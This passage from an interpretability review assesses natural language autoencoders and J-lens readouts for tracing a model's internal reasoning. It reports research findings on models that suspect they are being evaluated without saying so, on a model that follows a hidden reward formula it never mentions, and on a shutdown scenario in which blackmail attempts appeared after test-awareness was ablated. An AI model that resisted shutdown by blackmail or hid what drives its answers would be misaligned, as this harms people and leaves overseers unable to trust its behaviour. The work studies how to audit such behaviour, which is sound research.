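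The warm-start examples had to describe computation, so the language model that wrote them received the text along with the logit lens's top tokens before and after the stack, the tokens whose scores had risen and fallen most, and an indication of whether the prediction of the model under study had become more or less certain. It then wrote two or three short points on what the layers had strengthened or suppressed, which ambiguity they had resolved, and what they had prepared the model under study to output. V received only the change vector.

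On 5,000 new examples, FVE rose from 0.119 after the warm start to 0.503 after reinforcement learning. The reconstruction led to the same top prediction as the real change in 29.5% of cases, up from 11.9%. Hao then checked 100 explanations to see whether the predicted continuation was plausible in context and whether the claims about promoted and suppressed tokens were correct.

| | Token claims correct | Token claims wrong |
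|---|---|---|
| Continuation plausible | 20 | 28 |
| Continuation implausible | 28 | 24 |

Each criterion was met 48 times. If the two were independent, about 23 explanations would have met both, close to the 20 that did. In this small sample, a plausible account of what the model was about to write did not indicate that the account of what the layers had done was right, so a reader could not use plausibility to pick out the good explanations.

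The tool did best where few continuations were possible, such as "of" after "ranks" in "ranks of 1A athletics". It often recognised that a date or a name was coming but got the particular date or name wrong. Hao attributes this partly to missing information, because V never sees the text and different texts can produce similar changes. V also sometimes failed at the central task of describing what the layers had changed. Because a token was among the final candidates, V wrote that the layers had promoted it, when they had lowered its score.

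The choice of layers makes that mistake easy. The starting vector contains little beyond the identity of the current token, so the change across the whole stack is nearly everything the model computed, and describing it is close to describing the final activation. The sum also loses the order of its parts. If one layer adds "spider" and a later one adds "8", the total contains both but doesn't show which came first. If a layer in between removes "spider", the total contains only "8". A shorter stack would better test whether the method can describe a step. Hao plans to use a larger model next.

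Even a perfect description of a change would apply to only one input. It could include the fact that these layers added "spider" here, but not what they would have added for an animal that makes honey. The name "transcoder" normally refers to a tool that predicts a block's output from its input, whereas Hao's tool rebuilds the vector it receives. A version closer to composition could give R the earlier activation and the text, and have it produce the later activation. But R is a copy of the model's own layers, so it might learn to carry out the step itself and ignore the text.

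Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, used written explanations to carry out part of a transformer's computation. They replaced one MLP block with a wider network in which few neurons are active at a time, and generated an explanation of each neuron. A language model then predicted from the explanations how active each neuron would be, and these predictions replaced the wider network's first layer. The explanations apply to new inputs because each one describes when a neuron should fire. However, they cover only one block and require one text per neuron, so they are far from a chain that a person could read.

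### Predicting the result of an intervention

A translator could also predict what would happen if an activation were different, without describing the step. Li and colleagues have trained models to do this for patching experiments.

The experiment used pairs of factual prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of", each followed by a list of possible answers. For each pair, activations from one position in one prompt were patched into the other, and the experiment recorded whether the model's answer changed and to what. The explainer, a second language model, received the original prompt, the patched position and layers, and the inserted vector. It had to predict the outcome in words, for example that the most likely answer would change to "Italy".

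A copy of Qwen3-8B trained on such examples predicted the outcome for Qwen3-8B exactly in 64.0% of cases, compared with 5.0% for an untrained copy. Llama-3.1-8B with the same training reached 54.1%. Li and colleagues see the gap between the two trained models as evidence that a model can use access to its own internals to explain itself better than another model can.

The explainer hardly needed the activation, though. When trained without the inserted vector, it still predicted 59.9% of outcomes exactly. Many outcomes are predictable from the prompt and the location of the patch alone. In the test data for Llama-3.1-8B, patching the last token of the subject changed the answer in 449 of 478 cases in the lowest eight layers, but in only 21 of 77 cases in the top eight. An explainer can learn such regularities without examining the activation. They are true of the model, but they explain little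 about what a particular activation contributed on a particular prompt.

The predictions are also coarser than the links of a chain. Li and colleagues divided the model into four blocks of layers and inserted the same averaged vector throughout a block, so the outcomes don't separate the effects of neighbouring layers within it. The explainer predicts the final answer, but linking "spider" at layer 30 to a later "8" also requires a prediction about the layers in between. Li and colleagues see such explanations as a fast complement to other methods, and say that people must always check them against more rigorous techniques when the stakes are high.

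## Testing a link by editing an explanation

With an NLA, experimenters can run an intervention as well as predict its result, because R turns any text into an activation. They can edit a claim in V's explanation, use R to build an activation from the edited text, and see whether the model behaves as the new claim implies.

### From an edited text to a vector

Let h be an activation, z the explanation that V wrote for it, and z* the edited explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues run both texts through R and take the difference,

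Δ = R(z*) − R(z).

They then rescale this difference and add it to the activation while the model is running:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖.

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, and α sets the strength. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation. If the added vector is at right angles to h, the cosine between the new and old activations is 1/√(1 + α²) ≈ 0.89, about the same as between the two layers in the earlier illustration of reconstruction errors.

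Taking a difference makes up for some of R's errors. Without the rescaling, the new activation would be R(z*) + (h − R(z)). The bracketed term is the part of h that R couldn't rebuild from V's text, which the intervention keeps unchanged. Details that V invented appear in both texts, so their effects largely cancel.

The alternative is direct patching, which replaces h with R(z*), scaled to the length of h. This discards whatever V left out. The definition of composition given earlier has the same weakness, because it runs the model's layers on R(z) instead of the real activation.

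Rescaling also has a drawback when an edit hardly changes R's output. Δ is then short and may be mostly noise, but the formula scales it to the same length as any other Δ. Šekrst and Geld suggest first checking whether changing a clause affects the reconstruction. If it doesn't, they would mark the clause as unverified. If it does, they would use the difference to steer the model and test the clause against the model's behaviour.

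### A rabbit and a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "a starving rabbit". V's explanation at the line break mentions a rabbit several times, which suggests that the model has planned the rhyme before it starts the second line.

"Rabbit" was changed to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation, and the resulting vector was added only at the line break. At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model no longer ended the line with "rabbit". The most common endings were now "mouse" and "house", in about equal numbers.

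The steering reportedly succeeded roughly half the time. Fewer than 80% of completions ended in either word, and some were barely coherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Neither word rhymes with "grab it", so the edit called for a plan the model would have had little reason to make. Swapping the planned "rabbit" for another word that rhymes would have been a fairer test of whether one plan can replace another.

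Direct patching had no effect on Opus 4.6. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse", using an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had earlier located the planning. The two tests differ in both model and layer, so the layer may not be why the results differed. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list a poorly chosen layer among the possible reasons for their mixed results on Opus 4.6, along with a plan spread over several tokens and errors in R's reconstruction. Since an edit could fail for any of these reasons even if the explanation is correct, a failed edit is weak evidence against the explanation.

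### From reward to penalty

In the couplet experiment, the edited text contains the word "mouse", so the vector might simply make the model more likely to output that word, whether or not it had planned anything. A second experiment avoids this problem.

A user asks Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message) contains a formula that rewards even numbers. The model always gives an odd number without the formula but almost always gives an even one with it. Its answers never mention the reward, but V's explanations do.

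Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation of one token, the closing bracket of the tag around the formula. They averaged the vectors from five explanations of that token, added the result only at that token, and repeated the procedure ten times with new explanations. The model gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector, and all its answers were numbers.

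The original behaviour is fragile. It changes with the size of the reward, small details of the prompt and even the numerical precision of the computation, and it doesn't seem reproducible through the public interface to the model. Many kinds of disturbance might flip such a finely balanced choice, so the random vector matters because it rules out the explanation that any change of that size would have the same effect.

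This doesn't rule out a contribution from R, which is itself a language model. R may infer from the statement that even numbers are penalised that odd numbers are better, and encode that conclusion in the vector. Part of the inference from reward to choice would then have happened in R rather than in the upper layers of Opus 4.6.

### Edits in opposite directions

A stricter comparison uses two edits that should have opposite effects. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) used Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that writes out its reasoning and often interrupts it with doubts such as "Wait". The last paragraph of each explanation predicts what the model will write next. At paragraph breaks in the reasoning, Vitenko replaced this with a prediction either that the model would continue with the solution or that it would double-check. The added vector was a quarter as long as the activation. The table gives the share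 of continuations in which the next paragraph began with doubt.

| Added at the break | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit towards doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit towards continuing | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Each edit worked in the direction its text described, wherever there was room for a change. At greater strengths, even the control edits suppressed doubt, so the effect no longer depended on the meaning of the text. The strengths used in the couplet experiment may have been high enough to cause the same problem.

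Averaging edits over 35 places in one piece of reasoning gave less consistent results. The direction from the "continue" edits removed most doubts, and its reverse added many. The direction from the "doubt" edits had no clear effect on the number of doubts. Although the two texts describe opposite behaviour, their directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.022. Five paraphrases of the "continue" edit gave directions with an average cosine of only 0.754, though a reader would take them to mean the same thing.

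Vitenko didn't test whether V's explanations were needed. R might produce a similar direction from two handwritten sentences, one about checking and one about continuing. The NLA's FVE on reasoning text was only 0.30, so edits can evidently steer a model even when the explanations capture little of its activations. A successful edit shows that R can turn words into an effective vector. To show that V described this activation correctly, an experimenter would also have to find that the same edit works less well when the surrounding text describes something else.

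### Belief, instruction or disposition

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the reward experiment as evidence that the explanation captures the model's "latent belief about the situation", which its choice of a number depends on. Šekrst and Geld agree that the edited state affects the choice but offer a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would if told in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. The original state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards a certain output, since this steering would affect all three in the same way.

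The third possibility is the most damaging for a chain. If the state is already a disposition to give an even number, the edit changed the choice itself, so there is no step from reward to choice to test. The edited token comes before the user's request, so its activation can't contain a decision about how to answer that request, but it could still contain a general preference for even numbers.

The link from reward to choice can be real whether the state represents a belief or an instruction. The difference matters to an auditor who wants to predict what the model will do elsewhere, and further experiments could help tell the two apart. After the same edit, one could ask the model which numbers earn a reward, or have it choose between a program that prints odd numbers and one that prints even numbers. Information about the reward should affect both answers, while a tendency to output even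 numbers should affect neither. To separate a belief from a stored instruction, the prompt could state a rule and then give strong evidence that the rule is false, which should change the state if it represents a belief.

### What a chain needs

All the experiments so far relate one explanation directly to the model's behaviour. To test a link, experimenters would have to edit the explanation at layer l and predict, before running the model, both the explanation at a later layer m and the output. No published study appears to have done this with free-text explanations.

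*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* comes closest to this test. It injected 58 concepts at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B and used V to describe the activations at that layer and at later ones. V named the concepts more reliably at layers 12 and 18 than at layer 24. But the injected vectors came from contrasting prompts, not from edited explanations. The expected word was also the same at every layer, so the experiment tests whether a concept persists, not whether it leads to a different one.

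When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Opus 4.6 towards and away from awareness of being tested, they added the vectors at every layer, including the one that V reads. The resulting change in V's text therefore needn't depend on any computation between layers. *NeuroFaith* (2025) is closer in approach. It takes concepts from a model's own explanations of its answers, including answers to two-hop questions, and tests inside the model whether those concepts influence the prediction. However, those explanations describe the model's outputs rather than its activations.

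### A design for the spider prompt

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" would make a good first test. Suppose the model has sixty layers, with one NLA trained on layer 30 and another on layer 50. The test would check whether "spider" at layer 30 leads to "eight" at layer 50 and then to the output "8".

The experimenters first run V on every position at layer 30 to find where its explanations mention a spider. If they do at both "webs" and "is", the experimenters need to edit both explanations. If they edit only one, attention in a later layer could bring "spider" back from the other position.

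Next, they change "spider" to "ant" in V's text and leave everything else as it is, except that they delete any mention of the number eight from both versions. Changing "eight" to "six" would insert the answer along with the animal, so the edit would no longer test the layers in between. They repeat the edit with several explanations and several wordings, then average the vectors.

The wordings should stay close to V's style, because Neuronpedia found that R did poorly at rebuilding feature vectors from labels V hadn't written.

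R might still add "six" to the vector, since the text mentions both an ant and legs. To check, the experimenters can compare Δ with the vector they get by changing only "eight" to "six" in a similar text. A high cosine similarity would suggest that R added "six". They could also have V describe Δ, because *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* shows that V can read some combinations of activations from the same layer. But V might also infer "six" from "ant", so the first check is safer.

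Then someone who sees only the edited texts writes down the prediction that the explanation at layer 50 will mention six instead of eight and that the output will be "6". Some of the replacement animals should be ones the model is wrong about. For example, if the model says a lobster has twelve legs when asked directly, changing "spider" to "lobster" should lead to twelve, not the correct ten.

Finally, the experimenters run the model with the edit, and the second NLA's V describes the activation at "is" after layer 50. A judge who doesn't know which edit the experimenters made grades the descriptions. *Exploring Generalization in NLA's* suggests that a few NLAs spread through a network could cover all its layers, but this test needs an NLA trained at layer 50, because a V reused from another layer can miss information that is new at layer 50.

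The result should count as a success only if the answer changes to the predicted number. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses this criterion for interventions on written reasoning, instead of measuring how much performance falls, which is more common.

### Controls

The steering formula gives all edits at a given strength the same length, so the comparisons are easy to set up. The following table assumes that the model works out the number of legs from the animal.

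| Intervention | Expected result | What another result could mean |
|---|---|---|
| "Spider" to "ant" at layer 30 | "Six" at layer 50, output "6" | The model takes a shortcut, or the edit failed |
| "Spider" to "dog" at layer 30 | "Four", output "4" | If "6" again, the edits favour one number whatever the animal |
| Random vector at layer 30 | "Eight", output "8" | Any disturbance changes the answer |
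| Unrelated edit at layer 30, such as "a factual question" to "a line from a quiz" | "Eight", output "8" | Any vector built by R changes the answer |
| "Spider" to "ant" at layer 55, with an NLA trained there | Output "8" | The vector contains the number, or the model uses the animal later than expected |
| Δ added to the original layer-50 activation, for V to read | "Eight" | V infers the number from the animal |

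The last control addresses a problem specific to chains. Much of Δ may still be in the residual stream at layer 50, so V could infer "six" itself from "ant" and "number of legs", even if the model's layers had done nothing with the ant. The lobster wouldn't expose this, because V started as a copy of the model and probably shares its mistakes. The control adds Δ directly to the original layer-50 activation, which shows what V writes when the layers in between haven't processed Δ. Only the difference between that text and the text from the edited run is evidence for the link.

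A random vector is a weak control, because most directions in a space with thousands of dimensions may hardly affect the model. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses two stricter controls: a direction from the same procedure with shuffled labels, and a random vector whose statistics match those of real activations. It also checks the size of each edit as applied. When editing explanations, the counterpart of shuffled labels would be a vector from the same kind of edit on a different prompt, such as changing "violin" to "flute" in an explanation about music.

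### Reading the outcome

If the explanation at layer 50 and the output both change as predicted, and the controls give the expected results, the causal claim has good support on this prompt. To check whether the effect passes through the later activation, the experimenters can restore the original activation at "is" after layer 50 during the edited run. If the answer returns to "8", the effect reached the output through that activation. If it stays at "6", later layers must have got the animal or the number from another position.

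The output could change to "6" while the explanation still contains "eight". In that case the animal affects the output, but either the chain leaves out how, or V has described layer 50 incorrectly. If the explanation changes and the output doesn't, the model may be getting its answer from elsewhere.

If the model's answer doesn't change, the experimenters could check whether the edit worked by applying it to "The name of the animal that spins webs is". If the model now answers "ant", the edit can replace the animal, and the unchanged "8" on the original prompt suggests that the model gets the number directly from webs and legs. If it still answers "spider", the test gives no evidence about the link.

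A model could also use both routes. The edit would then raise the score of "6" without putting it first, so experimenters should record the scores as well as the answer. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small on sentences that require one of two names. Some features responded strongly to a single name, yet removing one reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names by only about 0.7, compared with an average gap of 3.73. Removing fifteen of them together still left the model correct on 98% of prompts, so the answers alone would have suggested that the features did almost nothing.

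Even a real link won't pass the test every time. J-lens swaps failed on many two-hop prompts, and editing an explanation is a less direct way to change a concept. The success rate therefore has to be compared with the controls' rates across many animals and many ways of describing them. Munigety found that rewording the prompts could weaken the effects of features that still responded as before, so a link that passes with one wording may fail with another even if the explanations look the same.

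## Whether the chain shows the alternatives a model considers

An experimenter who changes "spider" to "ant" in an explanation can learn what the model would answer about an ant, but not whether the model had considered an ant, or any other animal, before the change. Auditors often need to know whether a model had considered alternatives. For example, two models may both behave well when one is certain it is being tested and the other only suspects it, but a small change to the prompt could affect them differently.

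### What a hypothesis space requires

Suppose a translator returns "spider", "web", "silk" and "caterpillar" at a middle layer of the spider prompt. "Caterpillar" may be an alternative the model is considering, only a word associated with "spider", or the translator's own guess.

Only the first case belongs to a hypothesis space, which is the set of alternatives a model represents at some point, with their relative weights. To establish one, a researcher needs a set of alternatives that answer the same question and exclude one another, such as "spider" and "caterpillar" but not "spider" and "web". The researcher also needs the weights, which should add up to one, and a record of how they change with depth as the model resolves the question. The weights should also affect the model's output, so that giving "caterpillar" more weight makes a caterpillar's number of legs a more likely answer.

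The scores in a J-lens readout add up to one, but that doesn't make them weights on the alternatives a model considers. They cover the whole vocabulary, so "spider" competes with "web" even though the two are compatible. They also measure a model's disposition to say a word, which can be weak even when the model represents the corresponding idea with high confidence.

### Candidate answers

Gurnee and colleagues asked models to think of a member of a category, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. For each of fourteen categories, they took ten candidate answers and compared their order in the J-lens readout just before the answer with their order in the model's output scores. The two orders were usually highly correlated, and more so towards the end of the workspace layers. The lower ranks of a readout therefore contain some information about what else the model might have said.

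This is weaker evidence than it appears. The J-lens measures the effect of activations on output scores, so some agreement follows from its definition, as Gurnee and colleagues point out. The order also doesn't show how strongly the model favours each sport, because a 90% to 5% preference for soccer over rugby gives the same order as a 40% to 35% preference. A request to name any sport gives the model no evidence to weigh, so a low rank may just mean that the sport is a less common answer.

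Interventions don't establish whether the chain shows alternatives the model considered. Swapping "soccer" for "rugby" made the model answer "Rugby", but swaps also worked reliably with replacements from outside the model's ten most likely answers. A successful swap shows that this part of the activation controls the answer, but not that the model had considered the replacement.

Another readout looks more like real uncertainty. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. At the end of a 40-character line, the readouts went from "lines", "sentence" and "length" to "forty", along with "39", "41", "43", "fifty" and "thirty". We would expect an uncertain count to produce numbers close to the right one, and the task is hard for models. For Claude Opus 4.5, 14% to 56% of the top-ranked numbers matched the true width, depending on the wording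 of the request.

However, "thirty" and "fifty" are ten characters off and may appear only because they resemble "forty". The same could be true of "39" and "41", if nearby numbers have overlapping vectors. One could test this by stating the line's length in the prompt, so that the model has nothing to estimate. If the neighbouring numbers still appeared, they would be associations rather than alternatives the model was considering.

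### Long lists of related words

Gurnee and colleagues found clear examples of association when models read lists of words. After the single word "shark", the readout contained "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, the readout was mostly animals, including some that the list hadn't reached yet. When a list had 80 words from one category, nearly all 80 words appeared in the readouts within the first few items. They conclude that the model was representing the category through its members.

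An auditor would be badly wrong to treat every animal in such a readout as a hypothesis the model is considering. Some of the animals may be real predictions, since a list of animals is likely to continue with another animal, but that hardly explains why "swimming" appears.

Lists of unrelated words gave a very different result. Only about six of the words read so far were present at any comma, and only one or two at any single layer. If the same limit applies to hypotheses, a readout could miss most of the alternatives unless they resemble one another. Competing explanations of a situation are often quite different, for example that a user is joking or that a file is corrupt.

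### Choices that are already settled

In another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, the model saw a history of choices between A and B that ended in A. The prompt said that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. Although the prompt named both strategies, only the one that suited the outcome was strongly present in the readout, which contained "repeat" and "continuation" after a happy outcome and "switch" and "change" after a sad one. Swapping this content between the two prompts reversed the model's choice in both directions.

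Here the readout showed the option the model selected and little sign of the alternative. But the stated mood nearly determines the choice, so the model may not have considered the alternative at all. A fairer test would use an outcome that is neither good nor bad.

The experiment with blended country names suggests that the model makes some choices before the J-lens can read them, because activations settled near one country at about the depth where readouts become meaningful. Even with the most ambiguous blends, the later layers usually favoured one country on each prompt, especially in the part of the activation that the J-lens reads. If ordinary uncertainty works the same way, a J-lens chain starts at about the point where the alternatives disappear. However, no real text produces a blend of two token vectors, and conflicting evidence spread over several sentences might preserve both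 options for longer.

In one safety test, two incompatible interpretations of a situation did coexist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant and learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. As it read them, its readouts included "threat", "survival" and "shutdown", but also "fake" and "fictional". When Gurnee and colleagues ablated the J-lens directions for words that mark the scenario as artificial, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

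Removing one reading moved the model's behaviour towards the other, as we would expect if both had some weight. The words themselves could also have a less interesting explanation, because a model that takes a story to be fiction still has to represent the threat in it. The experiment also doesn't measure the weights, and the model still refused to blackmail anyone in 93% of runs after the ablation.

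### A user's supposed native language

NLA explanations can express hypotheses that no single token could, such as that a user's first language is really Russian. V's texts suggested this hypothesis in the early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched the explanations for names of languages in five transcripts, in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each case, the explanations persistently mentioned the language the model later switched to, well before it wrote anything in that language, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The Russian transcript's prompt mentions vodka, but "Russian" appeared in the explanations before that word. The model also still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

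V was therefore not just naming languages at random, but it is less clear whether the model was weighing alternatives. If it had been undecided between Russian and Ukrainian, we might expect some mentions of Ukrainian. The absence of such mentions means either that the model was considering only English and one other language, or that V names only the leading candidate. All five transcripts also ended in a switch, so they don't show how often V mentions Russian when the model goes on to answer in English. We would need to know that before using mentions to measure how much weight the model gives a language.

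The behaviour came from training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. To predict those replies well, the model had to infer the original language from subtle signs in the English text. This gave it a reason to keep track of several possible languages, so it is plausible that the model formed a real hypothesis about which one was the original.

### What a rate of 20% means

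Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closer to measuring the strength of a belief when they studied evaluation awareness. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, had V describe the activation at each, and had a language model grade the descriptions. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one description indicated that the model thought it was being tested. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

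By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of sixteen evaluations, and on seven of those ten it never mentioned a test in its own text. The measure flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. Steering and more realistic prompts moved the measure in the expected direction, so it can be used to compare evaluations.

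The rate at which V mentions an idea can't be read as a probability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a 20% rate of mentioning evaluation does not mean that the model believes it is being evaluated 20% of the time, or that it gives the idea a 20% chance. The same rate could come from a model that is certain it is being evaluated in a fifth of its transcripts and doesn't suspect it in the rest, or from one that always has a mild suspicion, which V only sometimes mentions.

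The rate also depends on the number of tokens. If each description mentions a test with probability p, independently of the others, the share of transcripts that count as aware is

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰.

If p is 0.45%, sampling 50 tokens per transcript gives a rate of 20% and sampling 200 gives 59%, even though the model is the same. Real descriptions of the same transcript are not independent, so the figures would differ, but sampling more tokens can only raise the rate.

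The measure can also be too low. In the blackmail evaluation, the NLA indicated test awareness less often than Opus 4.6 stated it in writing. The statement takes up a small part of a response thousands of tokens long, so a sample of 50 random tokens will often miss it. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the statement didn't mention a test, so V can leave out a belief that the model is stating at that moment.

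To calibrate the measure, researchers would need to compare it with the model's actual degree of belief. They could ask the model, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model asked a follow-up question may draw new inferences from the transcript, and may not answer honestly.

### Why one explanation can hide a mixture

Even if an activation contains several weighted hypotheses, V gains little by reporting the minor ones. Suppose the activation contains "Russian" with strength 0.8 and "Ukrainian" with strength 0.2, along two perpendicular directions of length one, and suppose R rebuilds exactly what V names. Leaving out "Ukrainian" then adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the squared error, while leaving out "Russian" adds 0.8² = 0.64, sixteen times as much. V has room for only a few short passages, and an unrelated detail about the text will often reduce the error more than the second hypothesis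 would.

Texts that do name several options can mislead in another way. In the reward experiment, for example, the explanations described both odd and even answers as still open. But V learned its style from the warm-start descriptions, and the instructions for those invited Claude to use words like "often" and "typically" where a model would be uncertain. An "or" or a "likely" in V's text may therefore be partly a matter of style, and it doesn't show how probable each option is.

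Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, identify a more basic limit. Let μ(z) be the average of all the activations that V might describe with the text z. If activations and reconstructions have length one, the expected squared error of a reconstruction u is 2 − 2u · μ(z). The best u points in the same direction as μ(z), which gives an error of

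2 − 2‖μ(z)‖.

The error thus depends only on the average. Lek and colleagues illustrate this with an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The text "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, as do all four directions, so the lowest possible error is 2 with or without the text. V would gain nothing by producing this text, even though it is true and informative.

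Their alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole distribution of activations compatible with a text, so it can reward V for writing "horizontal". Such a distribution could also show how much a text leaves undecided. If some activations compatible with "the user may be Russian" lead to Russian replies and others lead to English ones, the text doesn't determine how much weight the model gives that hypothesis. But the spread of this distribution measures a reader's uncertainty about the activation, not the model's uncertainty about the user, because a model evenly divided between two languages still has a single activation.

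A simpler method is resampling, in which a researcher has V describe the same activation a hundred times and counts how often it names each language. A minor hypothesis missing from one description may appear in others. The counts still wouldn't measure how strongly the model favours each language, because training pushes V towards whichever text scores best and doesn't reward it for naming languages in proportion to their strength. Comparing them with counts from a control prompt that states the user is Russian would make them easier to interpret. If "Ukrainian" appeared just as often there, it would be an association or a guess.

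### Models with a computable belief

None of these methods has a correct answer to check its results against. Research on belief states can supply one, because it uses text from a process simple enough that researchers can calculate what an ideal reader should believe.

The work began with Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers on output from hidden Markov models. Such a process moves between hidden states and produces a token at each move, with fixed probabilities. An ideal observer who knows these probabilities keeps a weight for each state. If η is the row of weights, the observer updates it after token x to

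η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1),

where the entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ for states i and j is the probability that the process, when in state i, produces x and moves to j. The 1 is a column of ones, and dividing by ηT⁽ˣ⁾1 makes the new weights add up to one.

One of their examples repeats a fixed 0, a fixed 1 and a random digit. An observer who joins at an unknown point gives each of the three positions in the cycle a probability of 1/3. If the observer first sees a 0, it was the fixed 0 with probability 2/3 and the random digit with probability 1/3, because the fixed position always produces a 0 and the random position does so only half the time. If a 1 follows, the 0 can't have been the random digit, since the random digit is always followed by the fixed 0. The observer then knows that the next digit is the random one.

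This is a complete hypothesis space, with a set of hypotheses, weights on them and changes in those weights. It also shows why the next token is a poor guide to the weights a model assigns. The observer knows nothing about the position at the start and knows it exactly after "01". In both cases the observer expects 0 or 1 with equal probability, so a list of likely next tokens would be the same.

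Shai and colleagues tested whether trained transformers contain these weights. For a process with three hidden states, the ideal weights form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. A linear map from the final activations to the three weights reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which weights belonged to which input, the fractal disappeared, so it was not just an artifact of fitting the map.

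Another of their processes produces two random digits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. No single layer contained the weights for this process, but the activations from all layers together did. If large models sometimes store beliefs this way, a translator that reads one layer at a time could fail at every layer even though the model has the whole hypothesis space, and one that reads several layers together would have an advantage.

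Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, looked at how the weights arise. They found that attention heads perform only part of the ideal update, in parallel across positions, and that adding this constraint to the equations predicts the resulting geometry. An accurate translation of a middle layer might disagree with the ideal observer because the model's belief is still incomplete there. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) finds that when several hidden processes shape the text at once, the model represents a separate belief state for each, in parts of the activation space that are nearly perpendicular to one another.

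### Belief states in more natural text

Real language has no list of hidden states to check against. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activity fills a triangle or a similar shape. Each corner stands for one hypothesis, and the points inside stand for mixtures of hypotheses. Merely associated features can produce the same shape if each covers a different region, so Levinson tested whether the position within the shape predicts the next token better than the best single feature does. Five of thirteen groups passed at least one of two versions of this test, and none of three random control groups did.

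One of the five, which seems to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person, also scored highest when Levinson steered the model towards its corners. But it passed the prediction test only near the corners, where one hypothesis dominates, and failed in the interior, where a mixture should matter most. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) keeps the known answer and makes the text more realistic. Jerpelea steered a Gemma model along one of eight directions at every token while it wrote ordinary passages. The active direction stayed the same for about twenty tokens on average, then moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. One can use the steered model's token probabilities to calculate exactly how likely each direction is to be active at any point in the text.

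Jerpelea then trained a small transformer from scratch on about 100 million tokens of this text. A linear map from its best layer explained 49% of the variance in the ideal weights. The map gave the true state the highest weight 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for random guessing. A second model, trained on text in which the state could jump to any of the other seven, did almost as well on the same documents, with 41% of the variance explained and the true state rated highest 52% of the time. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the current state, and the rest from knowing which states can follow which.

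The average activations for the eight states also lay partly on a circle, in the same order as the ring, even in passages where the state had not yet changed. States that tend to follow one another therefore had similar vectors. A translator that picked up this similarity might list two neighbouring states even when the model was certain of the one between them, just as "39" and "41" may appear alongside "forty".

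A researcher could use a set-up like this to score a translator. At each token, the translator would give a weight qᵢ to each state, and the researcher would compare these with the ideal weights bᵢ using the sum of bᵢ log(bᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero only when the two sets match. The researcher would also need to compare the translator's weights with those from the linear map, since a translator shouldn't lose points for reporting the model's own mistakes. The current version isn't ready for this use because Jerpelea deliberately chose directions that are hard to recognise in the text, so V and the J-lens would probably have no words for them. A test of translators would need states with names, such as eight topics, and a larger model than this experiment's 110-million-parameter one.

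## How a readable chain can mislead

Outside artificial set-ups like Jerpelea's, nobody can calculate what a translation should contain, so readers tend to judge a chain by whether it makes sense. But a false chain can also make sense. A chain may include content that the model never uses, and small errors compound from link to link, as described earlier. Other errors arise when the translator writes the text or when someone reads it.

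### False claims and what repetition is worth

A confabulation is a claim in an explanation that the activation or its context doesn't support. To measure how common these claims are, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. A smaller Claude model split each explanation into claims that could be checked against the text, then judged how specific each claim was and whether it was true. V was right about 64% of themes but only 24% of details. Most of the false claims were near misses. For example, when given a passage about Korean historical records, V named a Korean chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Zhang and Turner (2026) reported 28% accuracy for named entities in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*

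This pattern is a problem for chains because their links usually depend on details. In the arithmetic example, "a calculation is in progress" would be true at every layer, but the chain needs the numbers 21 and 42. In an example from Lek and colleagues, V got the theme right but the detail wrong. The source text gives Jonn Hart as a stage name and Di'Jonn Grizzell as his real name. V's explanation correctly described the text as giving someone's real name, but it offered three different names, all wrong.

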